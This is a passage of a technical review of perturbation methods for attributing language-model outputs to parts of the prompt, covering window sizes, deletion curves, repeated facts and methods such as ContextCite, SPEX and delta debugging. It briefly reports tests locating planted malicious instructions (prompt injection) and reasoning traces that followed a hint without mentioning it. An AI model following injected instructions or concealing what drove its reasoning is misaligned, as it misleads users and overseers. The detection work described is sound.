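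Using a model to fill the gaps worked better when many words were missing. It made an explanation method that removes about half the words at a time slightly more accurate by some measures. Pham and colleagues suggest that such replacements may be more useful for phrases than for single words. This supports using them for larger windows, but a long passage has many possible replacements, and each could affect the response differently.

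Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them. Miglani and colleagues' software can do this, for example by replacing "Dave" with a range of common first names. The average still compares the original text with that range. If the individual scores vary widely, the user learns more about the replacements than about the removed text.

The choice of replacement can also bias the test of an explanation. Pham and colleagues drew deletion curves both by deleting words and by replacing them, and each time the explanations based on the same operation looked best. Testing with both would at least show whether a method's advantage depends on the test removing text the same way the method does.

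The added content matters most when a prompt repeats a fact. In the meeting example, a newer email and a calendar entry both give the day as Tuesday, so deleting the email has no effect. Changing the email to Wednesday creates a contradiction, which can do far more harm than a missing copy. In Liu's experiments with competing statements, log-probability fell by 0.02 to 0.34 for prompts without a rival code for the same item, and by 1.38 to 3.24 for prompts with at least one.

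The change to Wednesday would therefore overstate the effect of removing the email. But if the answer also changes to Wednesday, we learn that the model is responding to the email even though the calendar still lists Tuesday, which deletion can't show.

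## The same explanations computed for words, sentences and paragraphs

To learn how the size of a removed piece affects an explanation, a researcher would vary only the size and keep the model, prompts and removal method fixed. A search found no study that does this with contiguous windows of tokens.

Two studies come close to computing the same explanations for words, sentences and paragraphs. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), the researchers replaced a model's internal states instead of its text. Changing one layer at a time had only marginal effects, so they switched to 2 × 2 blocks of neighbouring states. Different block sizes gave broadly similar results, and they went no larger because bigger blocks might exaggerate the important regions. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) varies the length of a damaged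 stretch of text and, as a control, drops the same number of random tokens. It doesn't score individual passages, because the stretch always starts at the beginning of the text and the study aimed to test whether the model used distant text at all.

The other evidence compares words with sentences, or tokens with larger meaningful units.

### Whether one model's removal effects predict another's

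Many commercial models are closed, so researchers would like to study an open model and apply the explanation to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 prompts, each with an instruction, a passage and a true-or-false question. The score is the log-odds of "true" against "false".

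They deleted each sentence of every prompt, one at a time, which gave 27,516 removal effects per model. They then repeated the test with single words, using a random 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions. These totals imply that an average sentence had about 17 words.

The squared correlation between two models' removal effects, r², is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's effects from the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The median r² across the 55 pairs of models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words.

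Removing one word usually changes little, so random variation between runs could hide the real effects. Five of the open models gave identical results on every run, so this can't have happened with them. The median among the ten pairs of these models still fell from 0.399 to 0.165.

Rounding could still contribute. The five models ran in a number format with only two to three significant digits. Rounding errors repeat exactly from run to run but differ between models. In the smallest model, two ways of calculating the same log-odds differed by up to about 0.1, which would matter for words with real effects of a similar size.

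Some of the agreement on sentences also has little to do with evidence. Deleting the question moves both models away from whatever answer they gave. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts that matched on the correct answer and on each model's answer. The median r² was still 0.175. Deleting single words breaks the question into smaller pieces, which may weaken this shared effect. But that probably doesn't explain most of the fall in agreement, because passage sentences alone had an r² of 0.404, compared with 0.017 after shuffling.

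The internal states of the open models suggest why explanations computed for single words differ between models. Deleting text moves a model's final internal state some distance in some direction, and the log-odds change only if the movement is towards "true" or "false". For single words, the distance was moderately correlated between models, with an r² of 0.538. How well the movement lined up with the true-or-false direction was almost uncorrelated, with an r² of 0.019, compared with 0.201 for sentences. Deleting a word therefore changed the models' internal states by similar amounts, but the answer the word had favoured differed between models.

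They tested words only on BoolQ. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two options fills a blank, the median for sentences was 0.152, lower than for words on BoolQ. Using sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that models will agree.

### Why agreement between models is not faithfulness

Two models can reach the same answer from different evidence. Accurate explanations would then disagree, and r² would be low because the models differ. Explanations can also agree but miss evidence, because a repeated fact can score zero in both models.

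Agreement between models makes it less likely that a removal effect is specific to one model. Agreement was highest when the answer depended strongly on one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ prompts by how much a single passage sentence supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%.

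Qwen answered "true" on most of those top prompts. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting text can't locate. Even in the top third, the match fell to between 40% and 49% when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, so an open model is a poor guide to mistakes it doesn't make itself.

### The better unit can depend on the method

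Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace a statement by an AI agent back through the conversation that led to it. If an agent promises a refund, for example, their software looks for the earlier turns that supplied the reason, then for the sources of those turns. They compared sentence and word units using Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and three scoring methods:

- averaged attention, which averages the model's attention weights
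- AT2, which weights attention in a way learned from removals
- AttnTrace, which repeatedly reads the attention with only a random part of the context present

Edge F1 measures how well the recovered links between turns match a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Source recall is the share of original sources found. ConFETTI and TauBench are collections of conversations with agents that use tools.

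| Method | ConFETTI | TauBench |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | Sentences better by 0.16 in edge F1 and 0.13 in source recall | Sentences better by 0.13 in edge F1 |
| AT2 | Sentences better by 0.11 in edge F1 and 0.15 in source recall | Mixed |
| AttnTrace | Words better | Words better by 0.07 in edge F1 and 0.28 in source recall |

Tang and colleagues attribute the first result to attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens. In their system, a turn's score is the highest score of any unit in it. With word units, one word or punctuation mark that attracts a lot of attention can determine a whole turn's score. With sentence units, the software adds up attention over all the tokens in the sentence, so a single spike matters less, but long sentences tend to score higher. The experiment therefore changes how the scores combine as well as the size of the unit.

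Of the three methods, AttnTrace is the most similar to removing text, because it leaves out some of the context each time. Smaller units give it finer control over what to leave out, which may be why it did better with words. But using words takes many more runs of the model, which Tang and colleagues considered impractical for long conversations.

The comparison used only 62 statements from ten ConFETTI conversations and 60 from ten TauBench conversations. Statements from the same conversation aren't independent, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. GPT models produced the reference links, with some human checking, so the unit that better matches those links may not be the one that better matches what drove the response.

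Researchers have also studied how the size of the cited unit affects citations that models write themselves. Tang and colleagues cite *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, an April 2026 study by Hexuan Wang and three co-authors, as evidence that smaller citation units can reduce attribution quality when they break up useful context. This is at most indirect evidence about removal, because a model can cite a passage that had no influence on its answer.

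### Meaningful pieces of code compared with tokens

Programmers' prompts have natural parts, such as a requirement or a block of code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for such parts, and compares it with TokenSHAP, which does the same for tokens.

They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, and kept only the prompts where the model's output stayed exactly the same. A good explanation should give the inserted sentence almost none of the total score. For TokenSHAP, they added up the scores of the tokens in the inserted sentence. In a harder version, they took the inserted text from another prompt in the same dataset, so it looked more relevant.

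| Inserted text | Average share of the score with FeatureSHAP | Average share with TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense sentence | 1.0–4.9% | 4.1–10.2% |
| Part of another prompt | 0.9–3.5% | 4.9–12.3% |

The ranges cover four models and two tasks, writing code and summarising it. Random scores would have given the insertion about 15% to 19%.

The test's design favors FeatureSHAP. Removing the whole insertion restores the original prompt, and the researchers chose prompts whose output stays the same when this happens. FeatureSHAP can make exactly that removal because it treats the insertion as one unit. TokenSHAP removes tokens from inside the insertion, leaving fragments that may alter the output slightly, and the small scores add up, as in the earlier password example.

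The result is still useful for comparing passages, because it shows that adding up token scores is a poor substitute for removing the passage. But it doesn't show whether either method finds the text that does matter. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient.

A person or program also has to define the meaningful units. For code, Vitale and colleagues used a parser, which always makes the same divisions. For written instructions, they used GPT-4.1-mini and ran it ten times on each prompt. On average, 86% of the runs gave the most common division, but this fell to 20% for the least stable prompts. An explanation can therefore change because the boundaries moved, even if the explained model behaves identically. GPT-4.1-mini's divisions were closer than simple sentence boundaries to those of a human annotator, who was one of the researchers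 (disagreement scores of 0.12 and 0.26, respectively).

In a survey, 37 people, mostly students, rated six of FeatureSHAP's explanations. The median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were both 4 out of 5. The survey didn't include token explanations, so it isn't evidence that people find larger units more useful than tokens.

### Units that people choose

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose their own units. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs and can then select any phrase to score separately.

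In one example, GPT-4o-mini advises a customer against a restaurant. Sentence scores identified two relevant sentences, but didn't show whether the advice depended on steak tartare being the only dish offered and the customer disliking raw meat. After the user divided the sentences into phrases, each necessary phrase received a high score. The fidelity score, which CafGa calculates from a deletion curve, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

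That gain is a reason for some caution, because the user chose the new units after seeing the first result. Someone who keeps dividing the text until the fidelity score rises may be fitting the units to one prompt. The gain would be more convincing if the same kind of division also raised the score on similar prompts.

Ten people used the tool to make explanations, and four experts then compared these with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large pieces of text and divides only the highest-scoring one. The experts preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

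These figures come from about 40 judgements, with four experts and ten sets of explanations. They measure which explanation seemed most helpful, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. The three options differed in their algorithms as well as their units, so the preference isn't clear evidence for any particular size. It does suggest that people like boundaries that follow the meaning of the text. Boyle and colleagues note that the automatic methods often produced groups of words that didn't match human intuition.

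### Size and meaning change together

Larger units gave steadier or cleaner results on BoolQ, in the FeatureSHAP tests and with averaged attention in Tokengeist. AttnTrace and the restaurant example suggest the opposite. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from measuring different things. A sentence can be a good unit for comparing two models but too large to show which phrase in it mattered.

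A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tests windows as long as a sentence but with arbitrary boundaries. Removing sentences instead of words makes the removed text longer and also makes its boundaries follow the grammar. On BoolQ, a test to separate these effects would remove runs of about 17 words that start and end anywhere. If agreement between models stayed near 0.45, length would explain the improvement, and if it fell towards 0.17, the boundaries would matter more. Without this test, the results support removing whole sentences but provide little evidence on whether a 20-token window would work as well.

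### A deletion curve has a unit size too

A deletion curve can favour explanations that use the same unit as the test. Suppose a prompt has four sentences of ten words each. One word in the first sentence adds 4 to the score, and each word in the second adds 0.6, for a total of 6. The other two sentences add nothing, and the words' effects do not interact.

A word-level explanation ranks the single important word first, while a sentence-level explanation ranks the second sentence first. Both correctly measure the effects of removing text, but which one scores better depends on the test.

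| What the tester removes | Drop using the word explanation | Drop using the sentence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked unit | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The ten top-ranked words | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| The whole sentence containing the top-ranked unit | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The last row also depends on how the tester turns word scores into a ranking of sentences. If the tester adds up the scores in each sentence instead of using its highest-scoring word, both explanations put the second sentence first and the test is a tie.

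CafGa's curves show the percentage of words removed, as in the second row, instead of the percentage of units, to avoid favouring large groups. Counting words doesn't always favour small units. Suppose any one word of the second sentence were enough to supply the whole 6. Removing any one of those words alone would then have no effect. The word explanation would remove the important word and nine apparently irrelevant ones, for a drop of 4, while the sentence explanation would still produce a drop of 6. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that some circularity remains, since both the explanation and the test work by removing text.

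Some tests use large steps to save computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, ranks the tokens by importance and removes them in up to 20 groups of roughly equal size. With 2,000 tokens and 20 groups, each step would remove about 100 tokens. If a single token determined the output, an explanation that ranked it first would do no better at the first step than one that ranked it ninetieth.

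Models are also harder to compare when they divide the same text into different tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in models that read DNA. One model, DNABERT-2, groups several DNA letters into a token, and masking letters changes the grouping. Masking 20 to 50 positions multiplied the number of tokens by 1.28 to 1.67. The deletion curve then reflected the new grouping as well as the lost evidence, which made good and bad explanations harder to tell apart. A language model can have a similar problem if removing part of a word makes the remaining letters split differently. Removing the same number of characters or words for each model makes the comparison fairer but doesn't prevent these new splits.

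### Keeping the amount of text equal

A test can also remove more text for some explanations than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two tests that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent. Both treat a token's importance score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. One keeps each token with that probability and measures how close the model's prediction stays to the original. The other removes each token with that probability and measures how much the prediction changes.

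An explanation with higher scores therefore keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second, which can improve its result in both. Suppose two explanations rank four tokens in the same order, with these scores:

- Explanation A: 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.29
- Explanation B: 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, an average of 0.45

The first test keeps 29% of the tokens on average for A and 45% for B. To remove this difference, Huang and Chan choose a target share π and raise every score s to a power α, so that

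(s1^α + s2^α + … + sm^α)/m = π

For a target of 0.45, A needs α = 0.5, which means taking the square root of each of its scores. This gives exactly B's scores, so the two explanations get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1 and calculate the area under the curve. In their experiments on Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed important tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

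They also separate two reasons a prediction might change. In one version of the test, the model can redirect its attention after some tokens are removed. In the other, the attention stays as it was for the full prompt, so the change comes mainly from the missing content.

This corrects for the amount of text but not for the size of the pieces, because the test keeps or masks each token independently. If a sentence explanation gives every token in a sentence a score of 0.5, the test masks about half of them at random and almost never masks the whole sentence. When the remaining words still convey the fact, the sentence will look less important than it would if the test removed all of it.

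## Methods that search over several window sizes

A user who doesn't know how long the important text is can try several sizes in one search. Coarse-to-fine methods remove large pieces first and divide only those that had an effect. Other methods remove many small pieces at once, from anywhere in the prompt, and combine the results to work out which pieces mattered. Both approaches can save model calls when only a little of the prompt matters, but they handle repeated facts very differently.

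### Dividing only the pieces that matter

Leap's PIZZA library includes a method called hierarchical perturbation, which splits the prompt into large overlapping chunks and deletes or replaces each one in turn. If a chunk's score is above a threshold, the method splits it into smaller chunks and repeats the process. The threshold is usually the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest scores.

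Suppose a prompt has 16 sentences, and only sentence 11 affects the response, with a removal effect of 5. A simple version of the search, using halves that don't overlap, goes as follows:

| Round | Sentences removed | Removal effects | Divided next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8, then 9–16 | 0 and 5 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12, then 13–16 | 5 and 0 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–10, then 11–12 | 0 and 5 | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11, then 12 | 5 and 0 | None |

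This takes nine calls, including the one for the full prompt, compared with 17 for leave-one-out. With 1,024 sentences, it would take 21 calls instead of 1,025.

The saving disappears if the important sentences are spread out. If each quarter of the 16 sentences contained one important sentence, the search would take 23 calls, rising to 31 if every sentence mattered. Repeatedly halving a prompt of n tokens until each piece is a single token creates almost 2n pieces, and overlaps could double that. This may be why Leap's developers estimate that the worst case takes about 4n calls or more. They say this is rare with a sensible threshold, and that a response relying on a tenth of the tokens should need only a fraction of n calls. They report no benchmarks but invite readers to run some.

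In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide text into grammatical units. Their method, MExGen, scores large units such as sentences, then splits the few with the highest scores into phrases or words. It then scores everything again, including the sentences it left whole. They split the top quarter of sentences for summaries by larger models, but only the top sentence for questions about a single paragraph.

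MExGen was tested with deletion curves, which measured how far the score fell as up to 20% of the tokens were removed. It beat PartitionSHAP, which divides text into spans of tokens, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On question answering with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, MExGen's results ranged from 54.9 to 57.0, depending on how it scored the units, compared with 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. Leave-one-out, the simplest scoring method, was never more than 2.5 points behind the best, so much of MExGen's advantage probably comes from how it divides the text. These comparisons don't show how often the coarse step skipped a sentence that mattered.

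AttriBoT, the system built by Liu and colleagues, removes each paragraph in turn to score it, keeps a fixed share of the paragraphs with the highest scores, and drops the rest. It then removes one sentence at a time from this shortened text. With ten paragraphs of four sentences each and a share of 20%, it removes ten paragraphs and then eight sentences, for a total of 18 removals instead of the 40 needed to test every sentence in the full text. The sentence removals also use much shorter prompts, so by their formula the total computation falls by a factor of 3.75.

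AttriBoT relies on the assumption that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences alone. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They found a correlation of 0.97 between the paragraph effects and the sums.

### One copy of the fact in each half

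Now suppose that sentences 3 and 11 both state the key fact, and either is enough for the response. Removing sentences 1–8 leaves the copy in sentence 11, and removing sentences 9–16 leaves the copy in sentence 3, so both halves score 0. A search that only divides pieces scoring above, say, 1 discards both copies and stops after three calls.

PIZZA, MExGen and AttriBoT all judge each piece relative to the others, which makes this failure harder to notice. The highest-scoring chunk always reaches the mid-range, however small its score. MExGen rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 before applying a threshold, and AttriBoT keeps the same share of paragraphs whatever their scores. If the two halves scored 0.00 and 0.02 because of some incidental effect, the search would continue into the second half and highlight a sentence that barely matters. The result would look like any other explanation.

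AttriBoT can recover one copy by luck. If it keeps the paragraph containing sentence 11 and drops the one containing sentence 3, sentence 11 becomes the only copy and scores 5 in the second round. If it keeps both paragraphs, both copies still score 0. MExGen can't recover a copy this way because it leaves the other sentences in place.

The correlation of 0.97 does not show that AttriBoT handles repeated facts well. When two paragraphs state the same fact, each paragraph scores 0 and so do its sentences, which fits AttriBoT's assumption. Liu and colleagues also judge AttriBoT mainly by how well it reproduces leave-one-out scores, which have the same weakness. They acknowledge the problem and strongly recommend removing duplicates from the prompt first. This is easy if a search engine has retrieved the same passage twice, but harder if an email and a calendar entry give the same day in different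 words.

One extra measurement, removing all 16 sentences and keeping only the question, would reveal the problem. The effect is 5, and without interactions the effects of the two halves would add up to the same number. They add up to 0, so the halves must be redundant. The same comparison works at lower levels. If the copies were in sentences 2 and 3, removing sentences 1–4 would have an effect of 5, but removing only 1–2 or only 3–4 would have none. The search should then report the four-sentence passage instead of discarding it.

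Overlapping chunks help only when the copies are close together. If the copies are in sentences 8 and 9, removing either half of the text leaves one copy, so both halves score 0. A chunk covering sentences 5–12 removes both copies and scores 5.

Coarse-to-fine search can also miss evidence against the response. MExGen and AttriBoT choose the pieces with the highest scores, and text that opposes the response has a negative score. In the earlier meeting example, they would rank the old email last, although removing it has a larger effect than removing either of the other two pieces. The effects of supporting and opposing sentences can also cancel out within a large piece, and the search would then never divide it.

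### Removing random sets of sentences

ContextCite avoids the problem of the two halves by removing sentences from all over the prompt at once. It works in four steps:

1. For each call, decide at random whether to keep each sentence, with a probability of one half.
2. Measure the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.
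4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

The penalty reduces the number of calls the method needs. According to *ContextCite*, this number grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In its tests, 32 calls were enough to match or beat leave-one-out and three other methods.

When a fact appears twice, about eight of the 32 calls remove both copies, which reveals the fact's effect. If either copy is enough to add 5, the fitted weights are about 2.5 each before the penalty shrinks them. The method finds both copies but, like Shapley values, doesn't show that they are redundant.

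Copies are harder to find when there are more of them. With five, each copy's weight should be about 0.3, whereas its Shapley value would be 1. On average, only one call in 32 removes all five copies, and there is a 36% chance that none of 32 calls does. When Wang and colleagues tested five copies of a malicious instruction, most of the passages ContextCite named were correct, so the right text can still rank highly when its weights are small. In the original tests of prompt injection, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

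*ContextCite* warns that a linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggests checking the model's predictions on removals not used to fit it. If nothing else affects the response, a linear model can explain 67% of the variation in the scores with two copies of the information, but only 16% with five. The check should therefore catch the problem more easily with five copies, provided that some of the test removals delete all of them.

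ContextCite still requires a choice of unit. It predicted the effects of removals less well when scoring single words on a reading test than when scoring sentences on other tasks. The paper suggests that this is because a response may depend on many words, and words interact more strongly than sentences.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose which sentences to remove next. Their method, CAMAB, estimates each sentence's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. Before each call to the model, it draws a plausible weight for every sentence, keeps the sentences with positive draws, and removes the rest. It then updates its estimates. On HotpotQA with 40 calls, removing the three sentences it ranked highest lowered the log-probability score by 0.68, compared with 0.61 for SHAP and 0.59 for ContextCite.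 People had marked CAMAB's top-ranked sentence as evidence in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP's.

CAMAB also gives each sentence a single weight. Pan and colleagues argue that correlations between its estimates show which sentences can substitute for each other, and they illustrate this with a case study. But CAMAB tends to keep sentences that already look useful, so when two sentences state the same fact, it may rarely remove both at once.

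MExGen can also remove units together, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit how many. One of its scoring methods fits a linear model to removals of at most two or three units, to stay close to the original prompt. With a limit of two, three copies of a fact can never be removed together. Even pairs are only partly covered, since 40 units form 780 pairs and five calls per unit would test at most 200 of them. The other method estimates Shapley values from removals of neighbouring units, no more than one or two positions away, so it can't detect copies that are far apart. Both limits reduce the side effects of large removals but leave at least one copy of most repeated facts in the prompt.

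### Searching for words that matter together

*XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to write a story about a doctor and his patient. Removing "doctor" or "patient" alone changes the story little, because the model can infer the missing word from the other. Leave-one-out would pick "his" as the most important word.

XPrompt instead looks for the set of k tokens, anywhere in the prompt, whose joint removal lowers the probability of the response the most. It calculates the gradient once and starts with the k tokens that have the largest gradients. It then repeatedly tries swapping one token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if it lowers the probability further. The user has to choose k instead of a window size.

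XPrompt can find both copies of a fact if k is large enough and its starting set already contains one of them. Adding the other copy then causes a large drop, so the search accepts it. If the set contains neither, adding one copy changes almost nothing, and the search may not accept it. Gradients may not help either, since they can be close to zero for redundant evidence, as in the small network described earlier. The search could therefore miss both copies. Even when it finds them, the final set doesn't show that they are redundant.

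### Estimating the interactions

SPEX estimates which combinations of pieces matter and by how much. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that gives each word one score treats "never" and "fails" as positive words, while SPEX finds that they are positive as a pair.

Testing every combination is impossible, so SPEX chooses its removals using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each important combination changes the scores in a distinctive pattern across these removals, and a decoder uses the patterns to identify the combinations. The method assumes that only a few combinations matter and, according to *SPEX*, can fail otherwise.

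SPEX describes the score with parity terms, which depend on whether an odd or even number of their pieces is missing. If the prompt states a fact worth 5 twice, the score has a constant and three other parity terms, one for each copy and one for the pair, each with a size of 1.25. Converting these to the interaction terms used earlier gives 5 for each copy and −5 for the pair. The negative term shows that the copies are redundant, which ContextCite's weights can't show.

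In another example, a trolley is heading away from five people, and GPT-4o mini has to classify the statement that you should not pull the lever as true or false. It answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. These words are spread over several sentences, so no short window contains them all.

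The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs many calls, about 20,000 for 100 pieces. *ProxySPEX* reduces this number by removing random halves of the text, as ContextCite does, and training decision trees to predict the score. A tree can easily represent a repeated fact by checking whether the first copy is present and, if not, whether the second is. The method then extracts the interactions from the trees. Its tests used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls for n pieces, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 pieces.

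Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of removals about 15% to 25% better than a linear model. SPEX needed more calls to show an advantage. Even with the most calls tested, it found more influential text than the linear model on only one of the four datasets.

ProxySPEX assumes that if a large group of pieces interacts strongly, so do smaller groups within it. A repeated fact satisfies this assumption because the terms for the single copies are as large as the term for the pair. The direct evidence is limited to 20 film reviews given to a small classifier and 20 captioned images. In both cases, more than 80% of the relevant smaller groups were also important. Good results with Llama models on two question-answering datasets support the assumption indirectly.

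Many copies of the same fact are a problem for these methods too. With five copies of a fact worth 5, the effect is spread across 31 parity terms, each with a size of only about 0.16, which makes it hard to distinguish from noise.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations on HotpotQA, because the annotators marked which text was needed but not how the parts combined. Agreement with their marks is evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences, but not that it identifies the right relationship between them.

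### Enough for the answer or needed for it

Another approach is to look for a minimal set of text, but "minimal" can mean two things. A set is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when everything else is gone. A set is necessary, in the sense used here, if removing it changes the answer. The smallest sets of each kind can be different:

| What the answer depends on | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest sets whose removal changes the answer |
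|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A or B | A; B | A and B together |
| Both P and Q | P and Q together | P; Q |
| Q, together with A or B | Q and A; Q and B | Q; A and B together |

In the meeting example, the newer email and the calendar entry are each sufficient for the answer, but the user has to remove both to change it. Neither result is more correct. A sufficient set is useful for shortening the prompt, while a user who wants to stop the model from giving the answer needs to know what to remove.

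Repeating facts in a prompt increases the number of smallest sufficient sets. If an answer requires three facts and the prompt states each one twice, there are eight such sets, one for each way of choosing one copy of every fact. There are only three smallest sets whose removal leaves the prompt insufficient, each containing both copies of one fact.

When several sets of sentences are each sufficient to preserve the answer, a search usually returns only one, and the order of deletion determines which. Suppose sentences 3 and 11 both state the key fact, and the user tries deleting each sentence from first to last, restoring it only if the answer changes. Sentence 3 is deleted because sentence 11 still states the fact, and sentence 11 is then kept. Working from last to first keeps sentence 3 instead. Each pass takes 16 model calls, not counting the one for the original answer, and the different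 results show that the text contains more than one sufficient set. The pruning methods of Rakotonirina and colleagues and of Chowdhury and Manocha also return one sufficient set, although they choose their deletions differently.

Delta debugging is a faster way to find small sets. Programmers use it to find the part of an input that makes a program fail, by comparing runs that fail with runs that succeed. Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* to find what in a prompt causes a wrong answer. They put a unique marker around each sentence and instruct the model to cite the markers in its reasoning. They then discard the sentences it didn't cite and repeatedly halve the rest.

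In their example, a model answers questions about Amazon's cloud services and gives a wrong answer because one sentence of the documentation is out of date. The model cites five sentences:

1. With all five, the answer is wrong.
2. With only the first three, it is still wrong.
3. With only the first two, it is correct.
4. With only the third, it is wrong again, so the third sentence is enough to cause the error.

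This procedure needs only the model's text and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If there is no reference answer, Zhu and colleagues run the same prompt at least ten times and treat the most common answer as correct. That answer can be wrong, for example if an outdated sentence misleads the model every time. They report that the method isolated problem sentences in a development benchmark and in a contract-auditing system.

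Halving what the model keeps works better for repeated text than removing one half at a time. If the outdated sentence appeared in both halves, either half would produce the wrong answer, so the search would find one copy and stop. A developer who deleted that copy would see the same error and have to search again for the next one. If the cause is split between the halves, neither half produces the error alone, so delta debugging has to try smaller pieces and larger combinations, which takes more calls.

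The first step is the riskiest, because it discards any text the model used but didn't cite. Macar and colleagues found reasoning traces that followed a hint without mentioning it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with models' own rankings of the text they had used. On news summaries by Granite 3.3 8B, the model's rankings scored 7.1 on the deletion test and MExGen's scored about 17. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the gap was at most 0.6 points on the same dataset. Citations may be a reasonable first filter for some models, but it would be safer to check that the cited sentences alone still produce the original answer. The markers and the request to cite them also change the prompt, so it would also help to confirm that the error still occurs with them.

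### Calls, access and what each method misses

The table compares the methods on a prompt of 100 sentences. The counts for the coarse-to-fine methods depend on how much of the text matters. AttriBoT's count is based on 20 paragraphs of five sentences each, with four paragraphs kept.

| Method | Calls for 100 sentences | What it needs from the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | Text or probabilities | Any repeated fact |
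| Hierarchical perturbation (PIZZA) | About 15 for one important sentence without overlaps, about 400 or more at worst | Text or probabilities | Copies too far apart for one chunk to cover |
| MExGen | About 100 to 1,000, plus those for phrases or words | Text or probabilities | Copies it never removes together, and opposing evidence |
| AttriBoT | About 42 | Probabilities | Most repeated facts, and opposing evidence |
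| ContextCite | 32 in its tests | Probabilities | Facts with many copies, and whether two sentences are redundant |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 in its main tests | Probabilities | Copies it rarely removes together |
| XPrompt | One gradient calculation, plus one call per proposed swap | Gradients and probabilities | Copies, if it starts with none of them |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | A numerical score, usually from probabilities | Effects spread over many combinations |
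| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | A numerical score, usually from probabilities | Effects spread over many combinations |
| Delta debugging with citations | A few if one sentence is responsible, multiplied by any repeated runs | Text | Uncited text, and further copies |

ContextCite's low call count makes it attractive when probabilities are available, but 32 calls may not be enough for every purpose. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ContextCite was behind SHAP on most measures at 40 calls, and still behind on HotpotQA at 60. The two studies used different comparison methods and calculated scores differently, so 32 is better treated as a starting point than as a guarantee.

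Explanations also change when a method uses only the model's output text instead of its probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the same pieces by the probability of the original response and by five measures of how similar the new text was to that response. The rank correlations between the probability-based ranking and the others were only 0.43 to 0.58 in two sets of tests. In a separate survey, 64% of participants preferred explanations based on one of the text measures and 31% preferred those based on probabilities. The survey did not measure which explanations were more accurate.

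## A procedure for choosing the window

The seven steps below are for someone who has a prompt and a response but doesn't know how long the important text is. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure. Some steps have direct experimental support, and others are based on reasoning.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a unit that suits the question | Mostly reasoning |
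| 2. Measure how much the output varies with nothing removed | Direct evidence |
| 3. Try several window sizes with shifted starting points | Direct evidence from images, reasoning for text |
| 4. Compare each removal with random spans of the same length | Direct evidence for whole passages and scattered tokens, reasoning for windows |
| 5. Remove promising pieces together, then test whether each is enough alone | Direct evidence from repeated facts |
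| 6. Repeat with a second replacement | Direct evidence |
| 7. Report the settings and how far the ranking changed between sizes | Reasoning, plus evidence that the settings change results |

### Choose a unit that suits the question

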